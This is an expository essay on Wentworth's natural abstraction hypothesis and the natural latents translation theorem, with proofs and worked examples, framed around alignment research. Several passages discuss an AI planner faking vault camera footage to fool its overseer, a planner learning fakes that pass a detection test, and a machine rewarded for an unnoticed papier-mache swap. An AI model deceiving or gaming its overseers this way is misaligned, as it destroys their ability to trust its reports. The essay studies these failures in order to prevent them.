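This is the same equation as for the two coin flips, with the angle θ in place of the coin's identity. Once we know θ, the remaining details of one gear don't help predict the other.

Other objects need a few more numbers. Wentworth told Filan that six numbers are enough to specify the position and orientation of his water bottle. When Filan pointed out that the lid might be open, Wentworth added a few more for the lid.

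Chaos is one reason so much detail becomes useless. Each time billiard balls collide, a small error in our knowledge of their directions roughly doubles. If an error of one nanometre doubles at every collision, it exceeds 13 centimetres after 27 collisions, and we no longer have much idea where the balls are. But the number of balls hasn't changed, and if they bounce perfectly, neither has their total energy.

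Wentworth generalised this in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which people pass a whispered message down a line. He imagines nested layers around a system, where each layer can affect those further out only through the next. The theorem is that information survives over a long distance only if the layers carry it with arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy, and all other information is eventually lost completely.

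To see why, suppose a message has two parts, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Everyone in the line repeats the first part correctly but reverses the second part one time in ten. The first part carries one full bit of information about the original, however long the line is. The second part carries 0.53 bits after one person, less than 0.01 bits after ten, and about 0.0001 bits after twenty.

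The theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is small, since a message could have a billion parts that everyone repeats correctly. Wentworth later admitted that he had assumed it was small because of intuitions from physics, and that this assumption is arguably false in general. The case for abstractability therefore still rests on observations such as the one about the sled.

The information that survives at a distance can also depend on direction. Filan imagined a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth replied that each broadcast is a natural abstraction within the region it reaches, just as the speed of a gear matters inside the gearbox but not to someone standing next to it. This answer is reasonable, but it means that a thing's surroundings partly determine its summary.

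### How this differs from Lewis's naturalness

Lewis measured the naturalness of a property by the length of its definition in terms of physics. By that measure, trees are not very natural, and shoes are even less so. Wentworth agrees that a tree's internal structure is messy, the product of countless accidents of evolution, but on his account the information about the tree that is relevant far away is still compact. This avoids some of the trouble that Williams found. Another layer of particles beneath the quarks would make every definition longer, but it wouldn't change which information about one gear is relevant to the next. Chan and colleagues think that cars are probably natural abstractions in the same way as trees, whereas philosophers dispute whether artefacts like cars can be natural kinds.

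On the other hand, naturalness in Wentworth's sense depends on what else exists. He gives the example of a single tree that survives the destruction of the Earth. Most of its DNA sequence would predict nothing far away, so it wouldn't be a natural abstraction. When many related trees exist, the sequence they share is a natural abstraction, because reading it in one tree helps to predict the others. A property's definition in terms of physics would be equally long in both cases.

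Wentworth also explains simply how people can be wrong about the things they name. When someone first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells, nobody concluded that the things in the forest were "cell-trees" and that real trees had never existed. People had been using a summary without knowing everything it contained. The word "tree", like "gold", already referred to something whose nature they could investigate.

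Filan asked whether people who called whales fish had missed the natural abstraction. Wentworth thought they hadn't. He compared concepts to clusters of similar things and placed whales at the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters. Fish are a useful guide to the shape of a whale's body, but mammals are a much better guide to its metabolism and genes, which are what biologists usually care about. If people became badly confused whenever they used a word with one another, that would be a sign that it had no natural abstraction behind it at all. On this view, facts about the world can determine what the central cases of a word have in common without determining where the word stops applying.

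### The diamond as several summaries

In February 2022, Wentworth applied these ideas to the diamond in the vault. He began with the probabilities the predictor assigns to videos, given the actions taken. The abstractions he looked for are therefore summaries within the predictor's model. They match divisions in the world only if the model is accurate in the relevant respects.

Wentworth's method takes the video frames X₁ to Xₙ and looks for a summary F(X) that has much lower entropy than the whole video and makes most frames approximately independent of one another once we know F. Later work calls this independence condition "mediation". If a crack in the wall is visible throughout the video, F has to include it, because otherwise seeing the crack in frame 10 would still help to predict frame 900. F can leave out something that appears only in frames 192 and 193, because it links only those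 two frames.

The same reasoning works within a single frame. Many patches of wall look alike, and a few patches are enough to work out the lighting of the whole room, so the wall's appearance and the lighting are also natural abstractions. For the diamond, Wentworth describes three kinds of summary:

| Summary | What it contains | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Look | Shape and optical properties, including tiny flaws | How the diamond appears in other frames |
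| Position and orientation | Where the diamond is at one moment, and which way it faces | Where each part of it appears in that frame |
| Dynamics | How position and orientation change over time | The next position, from the two before it |

The dynamics are a higher-level summary. If the diamond slides along a shelf and is at 10 centimetres in one frame and 12 in the next, we can expect it at 14 in the frame after that. The rule connecting three successive positions is the same throughout the video, so we could learn it from one set of three frames and apply it to another.

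### An imperfect fake

Suppose that a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of a diamond from frame 500 onwards. Wentworth argues that unless the picture is perfect, it belongs to a different abstraction from the original diamond.

Suppose that, before any footage comes in, the predictor gives a 30% probability to the diamond having a tiny scratch visible to the camera. If nobody interferes with the diamond, seeing the scratch in frame 10 should raise the probability of seeing it in frame 900 from 30% to nearly 100%. But if the screen shows a flawless diamond, the probability of a scratch in frame 900 is zero whether or not frame 10 showed one, so the early frames no longer provide evidence about this feature of the later ones. The diamond on the screen may look the same from frame 500 to the end, which makes it a natural abstraction too, but a separate one from the real diamond.

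This works even if no person notices the scratch, because the comparison uses the predictor's probabilities, which may depend on details too small for a human to see. A human simulator would miss any flaw that small.

### Off screen, and all in one summary

According to Wentworth, one difficulty is that the predictor may never compute what happens behind the screen. Its task is to predict the video, and once a screen covers the camera, it can do this by predicting what the screen shows. An efficient predictor may therefore not calculate where the real diamond is.

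If the predictor doesn't represent the hidden diamond, the direct translator has nothing to translate. Wentworth suggests using the predictor's summary of the dynamics instead. If that summary includes how objects move and stay put, we could start from the last frame before the screen appeared and run the dynamics forward ourselves. The answer would then follow from the predictor's model, even though the predictor never computed it. It would also depend on the assumption that the rules learned from visible objects hold for hidden ones.

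The other difficulty is that the method gives a single summary F that mixes together the wall, the lighting and the diamond, so we have to separate out the diamond before we can ask about it. Counting how many values F can take isn't enough to detect a fake. If the real diamond and the picture on the screen could each independently look eight different ways, there would be 64 combinations instead of eight. But adding a lamp with eight settings would have the same effect, so we couldn't tell from the count whether the new part was a second diamond or a lamp.

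Wentworth's idea is to do this by resampling. We delete one piece of the video, replace it with a random draw from the predictor's probabilities given all the other pieces, and repeat this many times with different pieces. Information that was in only one piece disappears immediately. Information that was in many pieces lasts longer because the other pieces restore it, though in practice it also slowly drifts away. If we resample the pixels that show the diamond more often than the rest, information about the diamond should drift away sooner than information about the wall, which would let us tell them apart. Wentworth hadn't worked out the mathematics when he wrote this, and described it only as the obvious next step.

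### A perfect fake

The analysis of the screen depends on the fake having some flaw that the camera records. If the screen instead reproduces every scratch and responds correctly to every change in the light, the early frames predict the later ones as well as they would for the real diamond, so the test finds no break.

If two videos are identical, no refinement of the summary F can distinguish the one where the diamond is there from the one where it is gone, because F is a function of the frames.

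The actions may supply information missing from the video. If the plan opens a hatch beneath the diamond just after the screen goes up, running the dynamics forward should show the diamond falling through, however good the picture is. But if the video and the actions are both the same in the two cases, the method needs further observations to tell them apart, such as the reading from a scale under the pedestal.

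It matters how common such fakes would be. A fake only has to fool the human judge, so it may well contain flaws that the predictor's probabilities would reveal and Wentworth's test would catch. But if the owner made passing the test one of the planner's goals, the planner would start to favour plans whose fakes pass it.

A perfect fake also separates two summaries that had always gone together: the diamond's appearance and the object that obeyed the dynamics. The appearance remains on the screen, while the object may have been stolen. Both are natural abstractions, so the hypothesis alone doesn't determine which one "diamond" refers to. The owner's usage does in this case, because she wouldn't call a picture of a diamond a diamond.

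### Gao on real trees and apparent ones

Wentworth's approach requires the predictor's model to contain something close to the human concept. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, doubts this in *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023). People have some way of judging whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool them. A machine that predicts people's behaviour gains much more from modelling that fallible judgement than from having a variable for what is "actually" a tree.

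As with the jewellers' imitation diamonds, a variable that matches every judgment people make must include their mistakes. A variable for what looks like a tree to people also predicts who will water a plastic tree.

Gao considers what "actually a tree" could mean. People can improve their judgement, for instance by studying biology, and the real concept might be the one they would reach if they kept improving it forever. But this process might never converge, might converge on the wrong concept, or might take far too long. Even a definite answer would be of little use for predicting what people will do tomorrow.

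The objection is strongest for a machine that mainly predicts what people say, such as a language model. For a machine that predicts the forest itself, the difference between real trees and imitations matters, because imitations won't grow or drop seeds. To account for this, Gao imagines a powerful predictor that devotes most of its computation to what will happen in the world, with perhaps a separate part that uses more human-like concepts to predict people. The human-like part would contain the fallible version of "tree", and the larger part might represent the forest without using the concept of a tree at all. He allows that "actually a tree" might be useful in the larger part too, or easy to derive from it, because some abstractions are more universal than others. Much of his remaining optimism depends on this possibility, but he expects a machine's concepts to differ more from ours as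 it becomes more capable.

One reader suggested that a machine trained in a real environment, with a person approving or disapproving of its actions, would have to learn how human words connect to the world. Gao replied that the approval would come from the same fallible judgement. If the machine replaced a tree with a papier-mâché copy and the person didn't notice, the training would still reward the machine.

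Gao also discusses an argument by Collin Burns, who works on getting models to report what is true. Burns argues that it might be possible to distinguish a reporter that gives the truth from one that gives human opinion using only the correct answers to a fairly short list of questions that people can't yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. If so, the truthful reporter has a short description. Gao accepts that this may be true but thinks it may not help, because something with a short description can still require an enormous amount of computation, and a neural network might need very complicated machinery to carry it out.

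The difficulty Gao describes is that the machine could have no variable for "tree" even if the word has a definite referent. His argument gives no reason to think that "tree" refers to whatever looks like a tree, because people who learned the facts would take back their mistaken verdicts, as they would with fool's gold.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tried to find the smallest difference in belief that would explain most of his other disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. As evidence, he quoted Yudkowsky's claim that an AI "is utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use.

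Wentworth then worked out what would follow if the hypothesis failed. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the machine's terms would be too long to fit inside the machine. A powerful AI could then not be trained to follow instructions reliably, since it couldn't represent what they meant. If its goal were to keep humans around, that goal would concern its own version of "humans", and it might replace us with something that met its definition and took fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth thought a 99% probability of disaster would be reasonable in such a world. He regarded the extreme case as a simplification, and thought it more realistic that the translation would fit but be long, so engineers would have to get many details right. He put about 10 to 20% on Yudkowsky being basically correct about this.

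In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky took a less sweeping view than the one Wentworth had attributed to him. He expected an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with ours where they served only to predict the natural world, and said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap for concepts to do with actions, and much less for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. His example was "easy to understand", a concept people have partly because thinking takes them effort. A machine without anything like effort might instead classify problems by which of seven kinds of method worked on them. But he thought even "easy to understand" might be general enough for the machine to have a counterpart.

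So the two men may disagree little about whether a machine would have a variable for the owner's crystal and its location. They disagree more about questions such as "Is the vault easy to guard?"

It isn't always obvious which concepts depend on the thinker. One participant in the discussion listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that do not. Another objected that whether two people count as married depends on how much weight one gives to law, religion and custom. Others argued that a machine that predicts people well needs to represent what they find easy or appealing, even if it doesn't share those reactions. This is a reason to expect the machine to have some counterpart for concepts that depend on the thinker, though by Gao's argument the counterpart might include people's mistakes about themselves.

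Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement was about training. Even if a good translation existed, he doubted that current training methods could reliably make an AI pursue any goal its builders chose. Wentworth answered that he had no faith in those methods either, and hoped for techniques that would find a concept inside a trained system and direct the system towards it. If he is right, the hypothesis matters even more to his plan, because these techniques can only work if the system contains the concept.

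### Whether values are natural

In 2020, Wentworth was fairly hopeful that human values could be a natural abstraction. The biology of a tree is a jumble of rules of thumb left over from evolution, yet "tree" is still a natural abstraction, so the same could be true of values even if they are a similar jumble. He suggested that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. *Alignment By Default* gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple embedding of human values. It gives about a 10% chance to the whole path, in which such an embedding forms and leads to a safe AI without any special effort.

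Wentworth later distinguished values from the things that people value. People care about trees, windows and other people, and hardly ever about quantum fields. He told Filan that the inputs to someone's values are variables in that person's model of the world, and that quantum fields existed long before anyone's model included them. If those variables are natural abstractions, a machine is likely to have them too. In a later comment, he treated the 70% as being about these inputs, although the original essay had applied it to values themselves, and he raised it to at least 85%.

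Wentworth had become more doubtful about values themselves. People with similar backgrounds can often work out what the others want, but values differ widely between distant cultures. He said this was the main kind of argument that made him think human values are not a natural abstraction. If they are not, a machine could have a variable for every person and object involved in a plan and still have no single variable that matched the word "harm".

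## 2023 to 2025: Natural latents and the theorem on translation

Wentworth's early case for natural abstractions relied on examples such as trees, gears and diamonds. It didn't specify what conditions a variable must meet for one learner to be sure that another learner's model contains it. From 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell worked on this question and settled on two conditions, which they called mediation and redundancy. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they proved that if a latent variable meets both conditions, anyone with a suitable model of the same observations has enough information to work out its value. They also proved that, without further assumptions, both conditions are necessary to guarantee this.

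The work on natural latents addresses the problem, made famous by Quine, that two models can make all the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures.

### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be footage from two different times or the states of two objects far apart. Alice explains the observables with a latent A, and Bob with a latent B. Each latent can consist of any number of variables. Alice could be the owner of the vault, and Bob the predictor.

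Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and that they give the same probability to every combination of values:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).

They can disagree about anything else. Each latent must also account for the whole connection between the two observables, so that once we know A, learning X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂, and the same goes for B. Bob's latent can otherwise be anything, from a tidy summary to a variable that includes millions of irrelevant details.

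Alice wants a guarantee that her latent A is a function of B, meaning H(A | B) = 0, for every latent B Bob might have. A faithful translation from Bob's terms into hers would then exist, but it could be very long, because the guarantee doesn't limit how complicated the function is.

### The two conditions

A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent once we know it:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

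The coin's identity met this condition for two flips, and the angle θ met it for two gears. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the December 2023 post that introduced the framework, compares Λ to a pipe between X₁ and X₂ through which any information they share must have passed.

A latent satisfies redundancy if we can work it out from either observable alone. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

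Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

which is the same as saying that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero. Suppose, for example, that X₁ and X₂ are two small patches from a picture of a red bicycle. Either patch is enough to tell us the bicycle's colour, so the colour is redundant.

Mediation requires a latent to include everything that the observables share, even partly, and redundancy allows it to include only what every observable contains. A natural latent satisfies both, so it contains all of the shared information and nothing else. The angle θ is an example, because we can read it off either the first gear or the third, as long as the first has turned less than a full circle.

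### One shared bit

The simplest case has three independent fair coin flips, S, N₁ and N₂, each recorded as 0 or 1. The observables are the pairs X₁ = (S, N₁) and X₂ = (S, N₂), which share the bit S but have separate noise bits. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | X₂ = (0, 0) | X₂ = (0, 1) | X₂ = (1, 0) | X₂ = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = (0, 0) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
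| X₁ = (0, 1) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

X₁ and X₂ are not independent, because each is (0, 0) with probability 1/4, but both are (0, 0) with probability 1/8 instead of 1/16. But the table splits into two blocks, one for S = 0 and one for S = 1, and the observables are independent within each block. If S = 0, for instance, each is (0, 0) with probability 1/2, and both are with probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. We can also determine S from either observable alone. S is therefore a natural latent.

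An exact natural latent exists only when the probability table splits into blocks like this, with the two observables independent within each block. The latent is then the block's label. Many pairs of observables have tables that don't split this way, so they have no exact natural latent.

Alice and Bob could explain the same two observables with other latents. In the next table, C is a coin flip independent of X₁ and X₂.

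| Latent | Makes X₁ and X₂ independent? | Bits of uncertainty given X₁ | Bits of uncertainty given X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | No | 0 | 0 |
| N₁ | No | 0 | 1 |
| S | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (S, N₁) | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| (S, N₁, N₂) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (S, C) | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Every latent with a "yes" includes S. If Alice uses S and Bob uses any of the other three, he can recover her latent by ignoring part of his own. But if Alice uses (S, N₁) and Bob uses S, he can't determine N₁ from his latent.

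### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The same is true in general. Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if M is any latent that satisfies mediation and R is any latent that satisfies redundancy, then R is a function of M.

Here is a short proof for the exact case. Suppose M has the value *m*, and let *r* be some possible value of R. Both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always equal R, so R has the value *r* exactly when both of them do. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given *m*, we can multiply:

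P(R = *r* | *m*) = P(f₁(X₁) = *r* | *m*) × P(f₂(X₂) = *r* | *m*).

But each factor on the right is just the probability that R = *r*, so

P(R = *r* | *m*) = P(R = *r* | *m*)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so once we know *m*, every value of R is either certain or impossible. Exactly one value is therefore possible, so R is a function of M.

Suppose one person works out R from X₁ and another works it out from X₂. Their answers always match, yet they are independent once we know M. Two independent answers are certain to match only if neither can vary.

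### Smallest mediator, largest redundant latent

Three facts about natural latents follow directly. Let Λ be a natural latent.

Since Λ is redundant, it is a function of every mediator, so every mediator contains all the information in Λ. This makes Λ the smallest mediator, a property called minimality. Alice's guarantee is an instance of minimality, because B is a mediator by assumption, so if A is a natural latent, A is a function of B.

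Since Λ is also a mediator, every redundant latent is a function of it. This property is called maximality, because it makes Λ the largest redundant latent. In the example with one shared bit, if f₁(S, N₁) always equals f₂(S, N₂), then changing N₁ alone can't change f₁, because f₂ doesn't depend on N₁. So f₁ depends only on S.

Finally, if Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same observables, each is a function of the other. They carry the same information under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If Alice and Bob each use a natural latent for X₁ and X₂, there is only one way to match their values, apart from combinations that never occur.

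Minimality and maximality also fit Wentworth's earlier reasons for expecting learners to converge. A learner with limited capacity has reason to use the smallest mediator, and one that must cope with missing inputs has reason to track the largest redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. The theorem requires only that Bob's latent make X₁ and X₂ independent, not that it be a natural latent.

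They suggest that scientists could use the same result to protect their concepts against future changes of theory, by checking whether each concept is a natural latent today. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory fully explains how those parts are connected, then any natural latent in the old theory is a function of the latents in the new one. General relativity, for example, has to agree with Newton's theory of gravity where gravity is weak and things move slowly.

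### Why Alice can't do with less

Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice her guarantee. The proof depends on Bob being allowed to use one of the observables as his latent. If B = X₁, then once we know B, we know X₁, so learning X₂ can't help us predict it. X₁ is therefore a trivial mediator between X₁ and X₂, and so is X₂.

Alice's guarantee has to hold for every mediator that Bob might use. He might use X₁ or X₂, so A must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition. Alice's latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it must be a natural latent.

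If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he keeps all of it instead of summarising it, like a predictor that stores the whole previous frame and predicts the next one from it. If Alice's latent were (S, N₂), Bob could not recover it, because he knows nothing about N₂.

The converse is only about guaranteed translation, so it doesn't rule out translating other concepts. Bob might happen to use (S, N₂) too. But to find that out, Alice would have to learn something about Bob in particular, such as how he was built or what else he has to predict.

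### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact natural latents are rare outside toy examples, so the theorem would be of little use if small departures from the conditions made it fail. Wentworth and Lorell measure these departures in bits. Let ε be the mediation error, the number of bits by which learning X₁ still reduces our uncertainty about X₂ once we know M. Let ε₁ = H(R | X₁) and ε₂ = H(R | X₂) be the two redundancy errors. Then

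H(R | M) ≤ ε + ε₁ + ε₂.

To see why, suppose we know M and want to know R. If we also learned X₁, at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty about R would remain, so our current uncertainty is at most ε₁ bits plus the information X₁ would add about R. X₁ could help us predict X₂, which nearly determines R, but mediation limits this help to ε bits. X₁ could also add information about R that X₂ lacks, but at most ε₂ bits of it.

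The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) reaches the same kind of bound using the Dangly Bit Lemma. Suppose a diagram shows which variables depend on which, accurate to within some number of bits. If Y is a function of X to within *e* bits, we can attach an extra copy of Y to X, and the diagram's error grows by at most *e*. The proof starts with the diagram in which X₁ and X₂ depend only on M, attaches one copy of R to X₁ and another to X₂, then drops the observables. This leaves two copies of R that are nearly independent given M, which is possible only if M nearly determines R.

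If neither redundancy error exceeds ε_red, the bound becomes ε + 2ε_red. The converse also holds approximately. If A has at most *e* bits of uncertainty given any mediator, then it has at most *e* bits given X₁ alone or X₂ alone, so it is approximately redundant.

For Alice's guarantee, the mediation error in this formula is Bob's and the redundancy errors are hers. So she can make translation safer by choosing a coarser concept that is easier to infer from each observable, even if it no longer captures everything the observables share.

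### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias. Before flipping it, she regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so the median shows which side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator, and ε = 0. Let R be the median of the first batch. R is a function of X₁, so ε₁ = 0. We can usually work out R from X₂ as well, because a coin that favours heads in one batch of 1,000 will almost always favour heads in the next, unless it is nearly fair.

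Summing over all 1,001 × 1,001 combinations of head counts gives ε₂ ≈ 0.058 bits. A rough check agrees. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. If the bias is within 0.03 of one half, the other batch's median is about equally likely to take either value, which leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty. Outside this range, there is almost no uncertainty. The range covers 0.06 of all possible biases, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

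With ε_red = 0.058, the general bound on how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about the median is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the median is a yes-or-no matter here, their best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time. Counting the two redundancy errors separately gives a better bound, 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The same bound applies to any other mediator. Bob might explain the flips by the shape of the coin and the way Carol's thumb moves, without ever having thought of bias. If his latent makes the two batches independent, it determines the median to within 0.12 bits.

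### Why a few large blocks are better

The theorem also applies to more than two observables, so Carol could treat each flip as a separate observable. This gives a much worse result, because a single flip reveals very little about a coin.

Suppose someone draws a coin from the bag described earlier, which holds a 90% coin and a 10% coin, and flips it 20 times. A single flip leaves almost half of the uncertainty about which coin it is, so the coin's identity is far from redundant if each flip is an observable. But if the observables are the first ten flips and the last ten, either block alone leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty. Any latent that makes the two blocks independent must then leave at most 0.006 bits of uncertainty about the coin's identity.

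For many observables, the December 2023 post had used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that leaving out any one observable loses no information about the latent. A die's bias nearly satisfies this over 1,000 rolls, since any 999 give almost the same estimate as all 1,000. But the errors accumulate, and the bound Wentworth and Lorell could prove grows with the number of observables. They recommend comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500 instead. This also weakens the condition on Bob's latent, which then has to make only the two blocks independent of each other, rather than all the individual rolls.

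Large blocks also help with words for kinds of things. Dogs usually have four legs, but some have three, so a single dog may not show the general properties of dogs. Two random groups of 1,000 dogs will give nearly the same estimate of how many legs dogs have and what their fur is like. The general properties of dogs are therefore close to redundant over large groups of dogs, though not over individual dogs.

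The choice of blocks affects which latents we find. Something that appears only in the first half of a video isn't shared between the two halves, so a natural latent over them doesn't include it.

### Temperature

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two small regions that are not too close together.

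Each region gives a precise estimate of the temperature. A cubic millimetre of air at room temperature contains about 25 million billion molecules, and their average energy of motion fixes the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. The other region gives almost exactly the same value. Once we know the temperature, the details of one region barely help us predict the other, because collisions between molecules quickly destroy any other correlation between the regions. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two regions.

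Suppose Bob has no concept of temperature and instead tracks every molecule in the gas between the two regions. His latent makes the regions independent, because one can affect the other only through the gas in between. If Alice rounds her temperatures to a thousandth of a degree, either region almost always determines the rounded value, so Bob's latent must determine it almost exactly too. In this case we also know the function, since he can average the energy of his molecules.

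The gas also contains redundant latents that carry less information, such as whether the temperature is above 50°C. We can read this off either region, but knowing it doesn't make the regions independent, because both might be at 51°C or both at 80°C. It is a function of the temperature, as maximality requires.

Which latent is natural depends on which parts of the world we compare. Suppose a sliding piston that doesn't conduct heat separates two gases. The piston moves until the pressures are equal, but the temperatures may stay different. The two gases then share a pressure, while each temperature is shared only between regions on its own side. Two people who talked about "the state of the gas" without agreeing on which regions to compare could have different latents in mind, and both could be natural.

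Natural latents can also relate a system's states at different times. In Wentworth's billiard ball example, the number of balls and their total energy are close to a natural latent between an early state of the table and a much later one. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a system in which some features almost never change over a certain period and everything else gets thoroughly mixed.

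### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The guarantee was weaker in the first versions of the theory. In the December 2023 post, redundancy for two observables meant only that each gives the same information about the latent as both together:

P(Λ | X₁, X₂) = P(Λ | X₁) = P(Λ | X₂).

Neither observable has to determine Λ. The pair (S, C) from the earlier table therefore counted as a natural latent, although C is an unrelated coin. X₁ and X₂ each determine S and leave C at fifty-fifty. The post's example is a latent that combines a coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu on a day in 2033. Such latents are called stochastic because they can contain randomness that the observables don't determine.

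This prevents exact translation. If Alice's latent is (S, C) and Bob's is (S, D), where D is a different coin, both satisfy the old conditions, but Bob's latent leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in the March version of *Natural Latents*, could therefore guarantee only that A is a "stochastic function" of B. Once Bob knows B, he can't learn anything more about A from the observables, but he may still not know its value. He could draw a random value with the right probabilities, much as someone who knows that a coin is fair can imitate its flips without predicting them.

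Even this guarantee needed an extra assumption, that A and B are connected only through the observables. Suppose Bob's latent is (S, C), and Alice's latent consists of S and a record of whether C matches N₁. Because C is a fair coin, X₁ and X₂ alone give no information about whether it matches, so Alice's latent satisfies the old conditions. But Bob knows C, so once he learns X₁, he can tell whether C matches N₁. The observables then give him information about A that B alone did not, which the theorem was supposed to rule out.

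Alice can avoid this by replacing her latent with a new one. She calculates the probability of each value of A given X₁ and X₂, then draws a new value at random from that distribution. The new latent is related to the observables in the same way as the old one, but it has no hidden connection with anything of Bob's. It still contains noise that he can't predict.

The July 2024 post on deterministic latents removed the noise by requiring each observable to determine the latent, at least approximately. This rules out (S, C), because neither observable reveals C. It also makes the extra assumption unnecessary. If A = f₁(X₁), Bob can add A to his own model by applying f₁ to X₁, which fixes how A is related to his latents. The September 2025 paper adopted this version, which guarantees that B determines the value of A. If A records whether a diamond is in the room, an exact guarantee means that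 B determines whether the answer is yes or no, whereas under the stochastic version B might have given only a probability.

The drawback is that fewer latents qualify. The exact bias of Carol's coin is not a deterministic latent, because no number of flips reveals all its decimal places, so she has to round it. Rounded to the nearest tenth, the bias has about a third of a bit of uncertainty given one batch of 1,000 flips. But rounding this coarsely leaves about 0.9 bits of mediation error, out of the little under 4 bits of information that the two batches share. Finer rounding reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy errors. Using the total number of heads in both batches doesn't help either. Anyone who knows that total and the count for one batch can find the other by subtraction, so the total doesn't make the batches independent at all.

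Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this drawback is minor, and that wherever there is a good stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is easy to show for exact latents, because one can always use the block label, but it proved very difficult for approximate ones. In April 2025 they offered a $500 prize for a proof, and in August they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". One step was invalid, and they couldn't repair it. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that step, but without a proof of the conjecture it was unclear how many of the earlier examples the theorem still covered.

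A new, computer-checkable proof followed in August 2026. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most a fixed multiple of the total error of any stochastic latent. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and further work soon reduced it to 96. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a multiple of 1,771 allows the deterministic latent an error of almost 1.8 bits, which is more information than a yes-or-no answer can hold. A multiple of 96 allows about 0.1 bits.

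## 2023 to 2026: What the theorem leaves unsettled, and the objections to it

The translation theorem assumes that Alice has a natural latent, that she and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that they already agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. Even then, it shows only that her latent is a function of his. The owner of the vault can't rely on any of these assumptions, and she needs more than proof that a function exists.

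### Two towns with similar weather

Suppose two neighbouring towns each get rain on half of all days, and on 90% of days either both get rain or neither does. Let X₁ and X₂ indicate whether it rains in the first and second town, respectively.

| | Rain in the second town | Dry in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in the first town | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dry in the first town | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Learning the weather in one town reduces our uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.47, so the two records share about 0.53 bits. But they have no exact natural latent. A redundant latent must have the same value whichever town we work it out from. Some days it rains in both towns and some days only in the first, so "rain in the first town", "rain in the second town" and "dry in the second town" must all give the same value. "Dry in the first town" must give that value too, because it sometimes rains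 only in the second. The latent is therefore a constant, and a constant can't explain why the towns tend to have the same weather.

Information theorists had already studied this gap. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the most information we can work out from either one alone. In 1975, Aaron Wyner defined it as the least information about the pair that a latent can carry and still make them independent. In the earlier example with one shared coin flip, both measures equal 1 bit, as does the information the observables share. For the two towns, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, the shared information is 0.53 bits, and Wyner's measure is about 0.87 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three amounts are equal.

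Wyner's latent is like a weather front that is either over the region or not. Each town's weather independently matches the front on about 95% of days. The towns' weather is independent given the front, but knowing one town's weather still leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the front.

Wentworth and Lorell accept that many pairs of observables have no natural latent, even an approximate one. Their usual remedy is to group observables into larger blocks. If we compare three towns on one side of the region with three on the other, and each town matches the front as often as before, either group leaves only about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the front. This works because the extra towns are all under the same front, and it would not be possible in a region with only two towns.

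Some familiar concepts don't seem redundant. One reader of Chan and colleagues' 2023 review asked about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three objects, but nobody could work that out from the rug alone. The number might be redundant across many groups of three, but someone would first have to sort the groups by how many things they contain.

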